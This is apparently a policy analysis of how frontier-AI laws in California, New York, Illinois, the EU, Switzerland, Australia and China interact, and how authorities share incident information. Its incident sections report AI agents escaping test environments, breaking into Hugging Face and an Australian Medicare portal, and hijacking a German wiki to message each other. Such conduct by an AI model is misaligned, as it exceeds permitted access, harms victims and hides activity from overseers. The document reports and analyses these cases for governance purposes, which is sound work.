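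- In California, the company is not a frontier developer and files nothing under the frontier law. An older state law still requires it to post information about its training data on its website.
- New York requires no filing under its frontier law because the model is too small. The same is probably true of Illinois, given how closely its law follows the other two.
- South Korea's safety duties do not apply either, but the company must tell users that they are dealing with generative AI. It probably needs a Korean representative as well, because foreign companies with more than 10 billion won (about $7 million) in revenue from AI services must appoint one.
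- Britain, Japan and Switzerland require no frontier filing. The company could offer the model to the UK institute for testing, but it need not.
- China requires a security assessment and registration before the company opens a chatbot to the public, however little compute it used.

So the AI Office would have a file on this developer, but no American state authority would have one under its frontier law. If the office wanted to exchange information with California about a fault in the model, California might have none to share.

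If the developer trains the model further and passes 10²⁶ operations, California and New York would require it to report critical safety incidents and publish a short report on the model, covering such matters as its intended uses and release date. However, the penalty clauses in both states apply only to large developers, so neither attorney general could use them to fine this company, with its $200 million in revenue, for ignoring these duties. If its revenue passed $500 million, the company would also have to publish a safety framework and send the authorities summaries of the risks from its internal use of models.

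### Differences that developers can absorb

Reporting deadlines are the easiest difference to deal with. A developer that reports every critical safety incident within 72 hours meets the deadlines in New York and Illinois, and is 12 days early in California. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois period starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot wait for a full investigation before reporting. One document can also meet the publication requirements in California and New York, because both states accept the required information as part of a system card, the technical description that many developers already release with a new model.

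According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), large developers in Illinois must also pay for an independent audit every year and publish information about the results. They can then show the results to anyone, so a strict rule in one state can help authorities in places that have no such rule, much as EU rules do through the Brussels effect.

Other differences create extra work for developers. New York requires a privately held developer to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or has done so in the past five years. The developer must renew this statement every two years and pay a share of the supervising office's costs. The EU and South Korea each require a local representative. California can accept a report made under an equivalent federal law in place of its own, but its law doesn't allow this for reports made to the EU. A developer may therefore have to describe the same accident on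 several forms. This is tedious but affordable for a company with more than half a billion dollars in revenue. Overlapping reports may be a greater burden for the authorities, which have few people to read them.

Differences in what counts as an incident cause more trouble than different deadlines. Under the Californian and New York definitions, a critical safety incident involves one of the following:

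- death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- death or injury after a loss of control
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

The last case does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such deception. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents injured nobody, so it might not qualify unless the agents had also deceived OpenAI. It is more likely to qualify under the EU's broader definition.

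The authorities will probably end up with different lists of incidents, which makes it hard to tell whether accidents are becoming more common. Developers could prevent this by reporting every doubtful case to every authority, since no state forbids voluntary reports, but they have little reason to volunteer bad news. California at least has a procedure for bringing its definitions closer to those of other jurisdictions. Its Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to change the definition of a frontier model, and it must consider the thresholds in international standards.

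### When one law forbids what another demands

A developer faces a true conflict if obeying one country's law means breaking another's, and Chinese law could easily create one. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids anyone in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. If the Commission asked a developer in Hangzhou for the records of a failed safety test and treated an incomplete answer as a violation, the company might have to choose between a European fine and a Chinese one. Whether the AI Office counts as a law enforcement body is debatable, but a cautious company would probably seek Chinese approval first. Swiss limits on giving evidence to foreign authorities raise a similar problem for laboratories in Zurich.

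Financial supervision has a well-documented example of such a conflict. In 2012 the US Securities and Exchange Commission brought a case against the Chinese branches of the big accounting firms, which had refused to hand over their audit papers on Chinese companies listed in America. The firms said that Chinese secrecy law forbade it. A 2015 settlement did not end the dispute. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges if American inspectors could not see the audit papers. The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022, and American inspectors examined the papers in Hong Kong that autumn.

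Ending this conflict took ten years, a credible threat to close a market and an agreement between authorities. The accounting firms could not have ended it themselves, however much they spent on compliance. The EU can also threaten to close its market to a Chinese AI developer, but it has less leverage over one that gives its models away and earns little in Europe.

American law can also create conflicts. The US National Nuclear Security Administration has tested Anthropic's models in a classified setting to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear weapon. If the AI Office asked for the full results, Anthropic could not lawfully hand over the classified part. The Commission might accept a summary without it, but would then have to trust the Americans' judgement.

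Export controls are a less clear case. When Anthropic withdrew its Mythos-based model because of them, it could comply with both sides' laws, since the EU's duties apply only to models on its market. A more direct conflict could arise over a model already on sale in Europe. The AI Act allows the Commission to request access to a model's source code, and American rules might treat sending that code to Brussels as an export.

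AI developers have also faced contradictory duties outside safety regulation. In May 2025, a federal court in New York hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep chat records it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this clashed with its legal duties to protect users' privacy. The case shows how quickly a global service can come under incompatible demands, although disclosing data to a safety regulator would raise different questions from keeping it.

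California's law makes exceptions that address some of these problems. Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or American national security, or to comply with federal or state law. They must explain what kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years. The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government. None of these exceptions mentions foreign law, so a Chinese company could cite trade secrets to justify an omission from its public report, but not China's Data Security Law itself.

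### What authorities may tell each other

Even a complete report from a developer may be of no use to people in another country if the authority that receives it cannot pass it on. California's law allows the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services to send incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but it does not list foreign authorities. Although the law does not expressly forbid sending them a report, an official who wanted to warn the AI Office or the Swiss government would have no clear permission to do so. A federal agency that received the report could perhaps pass it on.

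New York leaves its regulator much more room to share information. The office in its Department of Financial Services may send incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use, to "other governmental entities" at its discretion. The law does not require these entities to be American, and it lists the need to coordinate with other agencies as a reason to share. The department already supervises the New York branches of foreign banks, so it is used to working with regulators abroad. The AI Act also allows confidential exchanges with foreign regulators, so on paper the department is the AI Office's most promising partner in the American states.

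New York and Brussels would probably have to settle for a non-binding memorandum, because the US Constitution forbids a state to make an agreement with a foreign power without the consent of Congress. New York law exempts incident reports from the state's public-records rules, but that exemption does not bind authorities in the EU or Switzerland. The receiving authority would therefore have to promise confidentiality and be able to keep that promise.

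Two small changes to the state laws would help more than a common compute threshold. California could add foreign safety regulators to its list of recipients, and the states could accept incident reports made under an equivalent foreign law, as California can already do for reports made under federal law. Neither change requires the states and the EU to agree on how dangerous a model must be before their laws apply.

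### Do developers move to escape the rules?

Opponents of strict rules often warn that companies will move to places with weaker ones, a practice known as regulatory arbitrage. If companies do move, a country that regulates alone loses both the companies and its influence over them. In 2024 OpenAI argued against a stricter Californian bill by warning that engineers and entrepreneurs might leave the state. Governor Newsom vetoed that bill but signed a milder one in 2025, after which OpenAI and Anthropic stayed in San Francisco. Both companies also supported the Illinois bill, which requires audits, according to the Daily Herald. Only five senators and no members of the Illinois House voted against it.

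This is modest evidence against the warning, because a $1 million penalty gives a large developer little reason to move. Moving probably would not help either, because New York's law applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, and EU law applies to any model on the EU market. A developer that moved from San Francisco to Texas would still have to obey both laws to serve customers in New York and the EU. Withholding a product from a market, as some companies have done in Europe, is a more effective way to avoid the rules, and it does not involve moving the laboratory.

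Companies have more reason to move work that never reaches a market, so the risk of arbitrage is greatest for internal models. If a company uses a powerful model only to develop its successor, the place where it does so may decide which law applies. New York's law would not cover a model that a company developed and ran entirely in another state, and the EU's would probably not cover it either. A country that wanted to attract such work could offer cheap electricity and no oversight.

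Companies can also weaken rules without leaving a jurisdiction. Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and the state replaced it in May 2026 before any court had ruled. EPIC says the new version drops many important safety and testing requirements. The original law was not specifically about frontier models, but its replacement suggests that a lawsuit may put as much pressure on legislators as a threat to leave.

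The main argument for different rules is that governments can learn from each other's experiments. American states have borrowed from each other. New York set a shorter reporting deadline than California's, and Illinois added the audit. California has since created a voluntary system in which independent organisations assess AI models, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. The state will also have a register of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports.

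So far, the states have copied and changed each other's rules before anyone knew how well they worked. California's first annual summary of incident reports is due on 1 January 2027, New York's is due a year later, and the Illinois audits do not begin until 2028. Even then, a large developer that operates in all three states will probably report to all of them within 72 hours, so nobody will find out whether 15 days would have been enough. Governments can learn more from differences in what authorities do with the information. If auditors in Illinois found a danger that nobody had noticed in California's paperwork, other governments would have a good reason to require audits too.

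## How do authorities already work together, and what did the incidents of 2026 show?

Authorities in several countries have tested AI models together since 2024, but they had no common procedure for warning each other when OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers in 2026. In June an agent got into a portal with Australian health statistics, and Australia learned of it only from an email that OpenAI sent almost three months later. In July other agents attacked Hugging Face, which noticed them within days.

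### The network of AI institutes

Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK government listed the same members in December 2025. Neither Switzerland, which has no AI institute, nor China is on the list.

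In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes announced joint work on research, testing and guidance. Members would share the most relevant research results "as appropriate". That wording lets an institute withhold a finding, which it may have to do anyway if a developer gave it access on condition of secrecy.

Several bodies have since dropped the word "safety" from their names. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and a few months later the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* reports that the US standards agency also removed the word from the name of its research consortium in May 2026 and added the promotion of American AI technology to its tasks. The network has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,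 Evaluation and Science since December 2025, and Britain coordinates it. The narrower subject probably made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in, but it also moves the network further from accidents and enforcement.

### Three joint tests

American, British and Singaporean testers ran the first joint exercise in time for the San Francisco meeting. They tested Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B for academic knowledge, ability in several languages and a tendency to invent facts when answering from a given text. They found that small differences in method could change the results, as could the techniques companies use to run a model faster or more cheaply. Two institutes can therefore report different scores for the same model on the same questions.

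A simple calculation illustrates the problem. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking task in 30% of attempts. An institute that allows one attempt will usually record a failure. If another institute allows ten independent attempts and counts any success, the probability that it records a success is:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

Neither institute has made a mistake, but a minister who read only the two verdicts would think that they contradicted each other.

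Singapore led the second exercise, in February 2025, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. The participants tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts, which included requests for help with violent crime, other crime, breaches of privacy or copyright infringement, and attempts to bypass the models' safeguards. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. Both people and another AI model marked the answers, and the AI model's marking was not equally reliable in all languages. These differences should be relevant to Switzerland, which has four national languages.

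The same group tested AI agents in July 2025. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. The group used open and closed models and publicly available tasks. It focused on how to run such tests, because methods for testing agents were still immature. The United States is not listed among the participants in the second or third exercise.

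These exercises improve the methods that each member then uses at home. But they used open-weight models and public tasks, so the institutes did not have to reveal much to each other.

### What institutes share in pairs

Pairs of institutes have shared confidential results, above all those of Britain and the United States. The two governments agreed in April 2024 to develop tests together. That June, the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and gave the results to its American counterpart. In August, the American institute signed non-binding agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and planned to work with the British institute when giving the companies feedback (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). By the end of the year, the two institutes had jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release.

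The EU's AI Office has had an arrangement with Singapore since November 2024 that covers exchanging information, joint testing and common benchmarks. It also agreed in 2024 to hold a technical dialogue with the American institute. Britain has partnerships with Canada and Singapore, among others.

These arrangements did not give the AI Office access to the models that the British institute can test. In spring 2026, the British institute was testing Claude Mythos Preview while the Commission was still asking Anthropic for access. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission access to one of its models, whereas Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesman said the Commission would get access to Mythos,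 if needed, once its powers began in August. Although Britain and the EU belong to the same network, an institute cannot share a company's model with its partners.

The companies' own government can also interrupt the exchange. In October, the White House reversed its September request that American developers withhold new models from Britain, according to a Telegraph report relayed by Rozen in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*. The British AI minister said a recent summit with King Charles III helped bring about the change, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, but most countries could not count on such help.

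### Reports that anyone can read

Two wider projects rely on publishing information. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, drew up a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has run a reporting framework for the code. Companies fill in a questionnaire on how they assess risks, protect their models and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers without auditing them. The first group, in April 2025, had about 20 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The answers describe a company's general procedures, so a reader can learn that OpenAI has a process for handling incidents but not that it has just had an incident.

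The International AI Safety Report involves a wider group of countries than the network of institutes. China and Switzerland, which are not in the network, were among those that nominated experts for the first edition, in January 2025. The report mainly summarises published research and does not recommend policies. Governments can learn from it how models and their risks are developing in general, but not the details of recent incidents, such as whose computers an agent entered.

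In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, proposes linking the institutes with the UN's Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's 40 researchers published their first assessment in July 2026. Linking them would give more countries a say in what the institutes measure, but would not by itself entitle any of those countries to confidential results.

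| Arrangement | Who takes part | Does non-public information move? |
|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Little; members share results "as appropriate" |
| British and American institutes | Two governments, with developers' consent | Yes, including results on unreleased models |
| AI Office and Singapore | Two authorities | The arrangement allows it but does not require it |
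| G7 reporting framework | Companies that volunteer | No, the OECD publishes the reports |
| International AI Safety Report | More than 30 countries and international organisations | Hardly any; it mainly summarises published research |

### The attack on Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, its agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July during an internal test of their hacking ability. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, then disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents they were. On 20 July OpenAI concluded that they were probably its own. It then published an account that it had coordinated with Hugging Face, according to International Security Journal's *OpenAI and Hugging Face detail AI-driven security incident*.

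The victim told the public about the attack a few days before the developer did. The Commission could not yet demand anything, because its formal powers began 20 days after the attack ended.

Governments without a contact at OpenAI had to follow the news. The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents, which uses AI to summarise press reports. On 21 July, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) reported that nobody had stolen customer data. A week later, OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) added four more breached platforms and mentioned stolen data. By 23 August, OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) also covered models from Meta and Anthropic and an official investigation by the state of Alabama. The monitor is useful for counting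 incidents afterwards, but an official who relied on it on 21 July to decide whether to warn hospitals would have underestimated this incident.

The best outside account came from METR, a private organisation that evaluates AI models. It reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. A developer can evidently give an outsider detailed evidence within weeks when it wants to. In November, however, the Commission was still complaining that it had no overall picture of the companies' incidents.

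Whether OpenAI had to report the attack is less certain. The AI Act's exemption for tests before market entry may cover it, and Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* also limits the duty to report incidents to those involving models on the market. On that reading, if GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in the EU, OpenAI might have had to report Sol's part in the attack, but not that of the more capable unreleased model that International Security Journal also names, although the two acted together. That would be an odd result, and the Commission has good reason to resist it.

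A second case suggests that OpenAI does not always rely on this argument. In the spring, its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to message each other. OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, but a spokesman would not say when. Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether the company reported "without undue delay" or after journalists found out.

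### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is better documented, because the government had to table almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses these documents to reconstruct the events. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dates this to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026), although it was already the early morning of 19 June in Australia.

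| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since 18 June |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in the portal | 89 |
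| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and the national cybersecurity officials know | 93 |

OpenAI took 55 days to discover what its agent had done and another 29 to tell the Australians. Much of the 55 days is explained by how it found the incident, which was by looking back through billions of agent runs. It chose to wait the further 29 days, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he conceded the company should have informed those affected much sooner, even with partial information.

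The information then took nine days to move through the Australian government. OpenAI had emailed an address for public reports of weaknesses in the agency's websites. The email offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but nobody read it for a day and a half. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a week before the formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Australia was a founding member of the network and had an AI Safety Institute, yet the institute was among the last to hear. An official contact point for AI incidents, with someone on duty, would have prevented most of this delay at very little cost.

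The damage seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, and Albanese called the privacy side of the incident "minor". But Kwon agreed that the Australians might never have discovered the incident without the company's email. OpenAI told the inquiry that its agents had accessed at least five federal and state government websites, and that it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents. Anthropic said it had found no such cases on Australian government sites.

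OpenAI had no legal duty to send the email. Both companies acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was voluntary, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Kwon came to Sydney because OpenAI agreed to send him. If OpenAI had refused, a parliamentary committee could have done little to compel a witness in San Francisco to appear.

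Police have better tools for getting evidence across borders. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, or Budapest Convention, commits its members to help each other in criminal investigations and to keep a contact point available 24 hours a day. Australia, Switzerland and the United States all belong to it. But police need a case before they can use these tools, and HeadTopics reports that the Australian Federal Police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The convention is also much better suited to hackers who use AI models than to companies whose models hack by accident, because its definition of illegal access requires intent. OpenAI says that the access in this case was unintentional.

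### What EU and Swiss law would have required

If the portal had belonged to a health agency in France or Austria, the AI Act might have helped somewhat. A French official could not have relied on the Act's definition of a serious incident alone, because the agent apparently took no personal data and caused no obvious damage. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately and gives the developer five days after becoming aware of one to send the AI Office an initial report. The developer can add missing information later. The Commission has issued a form for these reports, and according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing.

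Applied to the two incidents, and assuming that both count as serious breaches and that no exemption for tests applies, the rules give this result:

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI became aware | 20 July | By 12 August |
| Initial report to the AI Office due under the Code | 25 July | 17 August at the latest |
| Duty of the developer under Swiss law | None | None |
| Authority abroad that could demand OpenAI's evidence | The Commission, since 2 August | No Australian authority under an AI law; possibly the Commission |

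Under the EU's deadline, the AI Office would have heard of a case like the Medicare one at least 24 days before the Australians did, but still 60 days after the access. The deadline runs only from when the developer learns of the incident, so it does not shorten the time a developer takes to find out. To do that, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents while they run. Article 55 may already require this as part of reducing risks, but nobody has tested whether it does.

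The report would also have gone to Brussels. Article 55 mentions national authorities "as appropriate", which means those of EU countries, and does not oblige a developer to tell the victim or a government outside the EU. In the Medicare case, the AI Office sent OpenAI its first formal questions in late August, when the company had already recorded the incident but the Australian government did not know of it. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI's answers mentioned Australia. Even if they did, the AI Office could have shared them only with a regulatory authority that had a confidentiality arrangement, and Australia had no AI regulator that could have signed one.

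Switzerland is in the same position. Its reporting duties fall on the victims. Since April 2025, operators of critical infrastructure, including hospitals, power companies and public authorities, have had to report serious cyberattacks to the Federal Office for Cybersecurity within 24 hours of discovering them. Under the Data Protection Act, an organisation that loses personal data must tell the data protection commissioner if the loss is likely to create a high risk for the people concerned. The EU has similar rules for victims.

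These duties work well when the victim notices the attack, as Hugging Face did. They would not have helped in a Swiss version of the Medicare case, because an agency cannot report an intrusion it has not discovered. If some of the 100 or more organisations that OpenAI informed are in Switzerland, the government may know of them only because a victim chose to tell it. The attack on Hugging Face also mattered to Switzerland, because its federal universities offer their model Apertus for download there.

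### What changed afterwards

Australia reacted most strongly. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned in September, but it did not publish the review. The news blog Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes several of the recommendations, including that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents. Albanese went further and announced that reporting would become compulsory. A new regulator will be able to impose significant penalties and evaluate models independently.

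Another recommendation concerns how the government could protect those who report early. It refers to Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict what authorities may do with information that a company gives the national cyber agency. Such protection fits Kwon's explanation for the delay fairly well, because a company that fears a fine has a reason to investigate for another month before reporting. However, authorities may then be unable to use the information to punish a careless developer. Australia seems to want both protection for early reports and punishment for carelessness. The review suggests considering a new crime for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models. The computer scientist Toby Walsh argues that the people in charge must be criminally liable, because the companies are too rich for fines to hurt them.

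The other duties under consideration are similar to the EU's and include security controls, management of serious risks, independent evaluation and a published safety framework. A developer that already meets the EU's and California's rules would have most of the documents ready. More important for cooperation, the AI Office would gain an Australian counterpart with which it could exchange confidential reports. But the bill will not reach parliament until 2027, and the government has not said how many hours or days a developer will have.

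In the United States, the White House's new AI task force declared on 9 October that developers must report security incidents and repair the damage. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* points out that the announcement did not specify how the government would monitor this or what sanctions would follow. The declaration came in response to another accident, in which test agents from Anthropic submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, the task force is working on a reporting process and has until about 1 February 2027 to make its recommendations. A process designed for American agencies might still leave foreign victims waiting to be notified. The United States agreed in September to set up an incident channel with China, but it is not open to Australia or Switzerland.

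In an open letter on 13 October, around 400 scientists from 34 countries called for an international body that would set standards for containing AI models with strong hacking abilities and keep a registry, eventually public, of significant incidents. A few days earlier, the Commission's Henna Virkkunen had said that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). She may be right for the EU if the Commission wins the argument about internal tests, but that would not help victims outside the EU, whose governments have no right to see the AI Office's reports.

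## Will the United States and China take part?

The United States and China have agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Neither has accepted foreign inspection of its laboratories or limits on what its companies may build. Most frontier developers are in these two countries, which restricts what other countries can achieve without them. Both governments will probably keep talking and may exchange warnings, but a binding treaty in the next few years looks unlikely.

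### The American position

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. US Vice-President JD Vance warned the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry and complained about foreign governments tightening the rules for American companies.

A year later, in New Delhi, the United States did sign. Swissinfo's *Dozens of countries call for ‘safe, reliable and robust AI’* reports that 86 countries supported the declaration and that it contained no concrete commitments. The day before it was published, White House adviser Michael Kratsios had "totally" rejected any global governance of AI. Signing was consistent with that position because the declaration created no duties.

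At home, President Trump has preferred company promises over legislation. On 29 September 2026, he and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. His administration uses "super intelligence" as its term for AI. The Associated Press reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. An auditor could learn things about a laboratory that no authority knows, but foreign governments have no right to see the findings.

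Trump's officials have also resisted foreign rules for American companies. In April 2025, the US mission to the EU objected to the draft Code of Practice in a letter to the Commission. That August, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. In December 2025, after the EU fined Elon Musk's platform X, the US trade representative named European companies, including Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions in return. Most of these disputes were about platforms and taxes, but if the Commission fined OpenAI or Anthropic heavily, the White House could respond the same way.

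By November 2026, Trump sounded more open to some rules. He told Fox News that he and Chinese President Xi Jinping both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). But he also said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He seems willing to make a deal with China but not to accept an international body. This is awkward for Switzerland and the EU, because an agreement between Trump and Xi might give other governments no role.

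### The Chinese position

China signed the declarations in both Paris and New Delhi, and its leaders say they want global rules. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as its likely seat. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. On the same day, the government published a 13-point action plan that calls for shared infrastructure, open-source models, common standards, help for developing countries and a strong role for the United Nations. The plan also supports risk assessment and safety testing, but it does not propose limits on training or foreign inspection of laboratories.

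The plan would suit China even if no other major power joined. Chinese developers give away many of their models, and an organisation that helps poorer countries adopt AI would also help those models spread. But safety is also part of China's domestic policy. Chinese authorities assess public chatbots before launch and can suspend a service. Non-binding national guidance from September 2025 lists loss of control over AI among the risks that developers should address. China has also proposed export controls on Chinese AI tools that are trained with sensitive data and can hack, according to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026).

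China could probably carry out an agreement more easily than the United States. Its government already has the legal power to stop a launch, whereas the US president would need a new law or the companies' consent for many possible commitments. But the United States could more easily convince others that it was keeping the agreement. Journalists, courts and whistleblowers make it easier to find out what happens in California than in Hangzhou, where secrecy laws restrict what a company may tell foreign officials.

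### The dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, under President Joe Biden, but did not agree on a second round. In September 2026, the two countries held a first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it. On 25 September, after Trump and Xi had met in Washington, the White House announced a channel for AI incidents and further talks by November.

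The channel is meant to prevent misunderstandings as well as spread warnings. If an escaped American AI agent entered a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials might take it for a deliberate attack, and an early call from Washington could reassure them. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who calls a hotline a step in the right direction for such cases.

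But a government can only report incidents it knows about. OpenAI took 55 days to discover that its agent had entered the Australian Medicare portal. If the portal had been Chinese, American officials would have had nothing to report during that time, and no federal law would then have required OpenAI to tell them. The hotline therefore depends on good domestic reporting, and the White House task force is still working on a process for it.

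In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese side had more detailed plans, according to people close to its negotiators cited in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster. It wanted to define what counts as a major risk, settle which incidents each side must report and how quickly, decide what should happen if a side failed to report, and bring more countries' views into the discussion. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that ten days before the next session was due, public statements had not specified who would staff the channel.

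The session was set for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. As of early December, there seems to be no public account of it, so it is unclear whether officials met that day or what they agreed. Three days before the planned date, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in a Caixin article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the two governments discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

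Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made by AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xi's own words were more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes his call to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, without any mention of weapons.

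VOA reports that the military understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. It is also vague. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers far more military activity, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

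The trade dispute could also end the dialogue, even if officials agree completely about dangerous models, because the AI talks belong to the same negotiations as the trade truce. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries. China did not retaliate at first. On 24 November it extended a pause on its own restrictions on exporting critical minerals, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. But by 4 December its foreign ministry was warning of a "technological iron curtain". The truce runs until 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi have another chance to keep the dispute from ending the talks when they meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

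### What the developers want

Some of the companies want more coordination than their government does. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed three steps:

- outside evaluators who work inside the companies
- coordination within the industry on the pace of progress
- global cooperation

Anthropic committed to accepting evaluators regardless of what its competitors did. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to match that commitment. Employees of AI companies also called for coordination in the letter *Pacing the Frontier*.

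A company that lets evaluators in gives up some secrecy but can keep building at full speed, which may explain why this step came first. Slowing down is harder. A company that does so alone may lose customers and staff to its rivals. Competitors that agree to slow down together could face a case under American competition law, so they would probably need the government's approval. The commitments also don't bind any Chinese developer.

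Mark Zuckerberg disagreed with Amodei. On 15 September he implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. This is a fair example of a company acting responsibly on its own, but it is weak evidence of what Meta would do if a delay could permanently weaken its position. Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, sounded more worried in an essay of 22 November. VOA quotes him as saying that humanity could hardly keep control over a vastly more capable superintelligence, and that researchers must depart from the "default path".

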